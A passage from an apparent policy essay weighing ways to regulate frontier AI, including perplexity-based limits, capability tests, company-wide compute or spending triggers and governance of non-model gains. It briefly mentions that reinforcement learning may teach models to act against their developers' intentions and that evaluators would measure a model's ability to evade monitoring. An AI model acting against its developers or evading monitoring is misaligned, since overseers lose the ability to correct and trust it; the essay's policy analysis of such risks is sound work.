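Spending is a better warning sign in laboratory biology. A model can attempt a coding task 64 times at trivial cost, but Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, and they note that many take days. Anyone who trained a model by RL on real experiments would need a laboratory, materials and staff or robots, which a regulator could notice more easily than a set of hacking challenges. Tracking spending would not help against someone who fine-tunes a model on written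 results.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the base model instead. Developers would compare models by perplexity, the measure that Yue and colleagues applied to single solutions, or equivalently by its logarithm, pre-training loss. Both fall as a model gets better at predicting text.

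A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for violations.

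Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it does not change if a developer finds a way to train an equally good base model with a tenth of the computation. For this reason, a METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity much better than compute alone, though perhaps not the right measure for setting the pace of development.

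The main weakness of a limit based on loss is that it ignores everything after pre-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is clear from OpenAI's loss figures, which Kaplan compared with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests.

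| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a better base model than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, and much of that gain came from RL. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but rising scores of 130, 133 and 140.

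These figures also strengthen the estimates of what reasoning training added to GPT-4o, which assumed that o1 and o3 shared its base model. The nearly identical losses make it unlikely that a much better base model explains the gains, though they don't prove that the three models shared one. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that Anthropic obtained the scores under differing test conditions, so they are less exact than they look.

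The other two drawbacks Kaplan raises concern how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. It could also put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against their developers' intentions. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warns that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

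These objections are convincing against a limit that uses loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's full proposal, which Kaplan himself says would combine loss with other measurements. The companies would also need a shared set of test data, because each now measures loss on its own data and in its own units. OpenAI, for example, uses text from its private codebase.

Loss and capability have also recently diverged in the opposite direction. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Capability scores did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why. Post-training may not yet have caught up with the better base models. If so, current test scores understate what further training could add,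 and evaluators should consider more fine-tuning for a model with an unusually low loss and a middling score before they judge it safe.

### Measured capability and company size

Kaplan would also track the model's overall capability after post-training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. Usefully, a trigger based on measured capability works the same way whether a gain came from pre-training, RL or a clever dataset.

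Unlike a compute threshold, a rule based on capability tests can apply only once there is a model to test, and by then a thief may already have had a chance to steal it. The test results also depend on how well the testers elicit the model's abilities, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve.

A general index is also a poor guide to narrow skills. Averaging over many subjects would mostly hide the Thomson Reuters model's large gain on legal tasks and small loss on coding, and it could also hide the gains of a model trained only for hacking. A capability trigger for dangerous skills therefore has to use tests of those skills. The Frontier Model Forum describes similar thresholds that companies already set in advance in their safety frameworks.

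A rule can also apply to a company because of its size, as California's heaviest duties do. Such a rule covers unreleased models, post-training and experiments, and nobody has to decide which model a reusable environment belongs to. Kaplan argues that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, even though the amount used to train one model is a poor guide to that model's ability. If so, a company's total computing budget is a better measure than any single model's compute.

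Revenue is a less reliable measure of size, since a well-funded new company may have almost none. Total spending on AI research and development would cover computing, data and staff, so a developer could not avoid the rule by moving money from one to another. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes company-wide reporting on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing. If regulators also required the computing figures to be broken down by training stage and subject, evaluators would learn much of what they would otherwise need from a list of tasks.

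### Gains outside the model

None of these measures fully covers what people do with a model after its developer finishes training it. Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pre-training nor standard post-training, and divide them into three main kinds.

| Gain | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computation while the model is in use | A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as o3-mini at its high setting |
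| Systems gain | Tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning for a narrow use | Google's Big Sleep, a model with a code browser and debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw |
| Asset gain | Restricted data, equipment or expertise | A government could combine a model with secret knowledge of software flaws |

They expect further gains if models control robots, keep learning while in use, or interact in large numbers. Gains from post-training are hard to classify as model or non-model gains. They count gains from a developer's ordinary RL as model gains, and gains from fine-tuning for a narrow use as systems gains. Cursor's Composer 2 could count as either, because Cursor trained it for one kind of work but reportedly used several times the compute that went into the original model.

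Goemans and colleagues recommend adding several layers to rules about models. System governance would apply to companies that build products that are much more capable than the underlying model alone. Entity governance would cover a company's structure, culture and internal controls. Agent governance would limit what AI agents may do and make their actions traceable. Cloud governance would have computing providers check their customers or look for signs of misuse. Each layer has problems. For example, regulators would struggle to find the few important products among thousands, and company licences could protect established firms from competition.

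One objection is that the base model still limits what tools and extra computation can achieve. Most of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that frontier models may continue to set the upper limit, but answer that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve. They want the new layers to complement rules about models.

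Rules that track post-training data and spending are a good answer for open-weight models but a less complete one for frontier developers. If a danger first appears at the frontier, the company that trained the model is still best placed to catch it. A year or two later, a cheaper model with good tools or fine-tuning may reach the same level, and the original company's safeguards will no longer help.

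### Which rule suits which actor

Frontier developers are few, large and easy to identify, so the duty to test and report should depend on a company's total research spending or compute. Measured capability should determine the safeguards for each model. The developer should give independent evaluators a confidential list of the subjects its post-training covers and the compute used on each. Loss would be a useful early warning before post-training starts, but developers should not treat a high loss as proof that a model is weak.

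An outside firm that adapts an open-weight model may be too small to fall under a company-wide rule, and its training may use too little compute to meet the EU's one-third test. For such firms, the purpose of the training and the resulting change in capabilities matter more than size or compute. A firm that deliberately trains a model for hacking or work with pathogens should test it before release, however little it spent. A firm that trains a general agent should at least run inexpensive hacking tests on the original and finished models and investigate any large rise. Thomson Reuters could then comply with a few tests, while a team like that of Li and colleagues would face a full evaluation despite its small budget.

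A small malicious group won't report its data or spending, so rules can reach it only through its suppliers. The first is the developer of an open-weight model, who can estimate before release how much capability a modest set of tasks and a rented cluster would add. Companies that sell training as a service could check customers who ask for help with dangerous skills. Kourabi and Patel describe several start-ups that already run RL for businesses, often on Qwen models. Suppliers of hacking or biology tasks could make similar checks, though a group with enough expertise can write its own tasks.

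Cloud providers could also look for suspicious training runs, but Goemans and colleagues warn that customer checks may conflict with privacy law and that harmful use may not look unusual enough to be noticed. A group with its own chips would avoid such checks entirely. For that case, Goemans and colleagues recommend defences that work whatever model the attacker has, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The US government's AI Action Plan requires this screening of suppliers to federally funded researchers.
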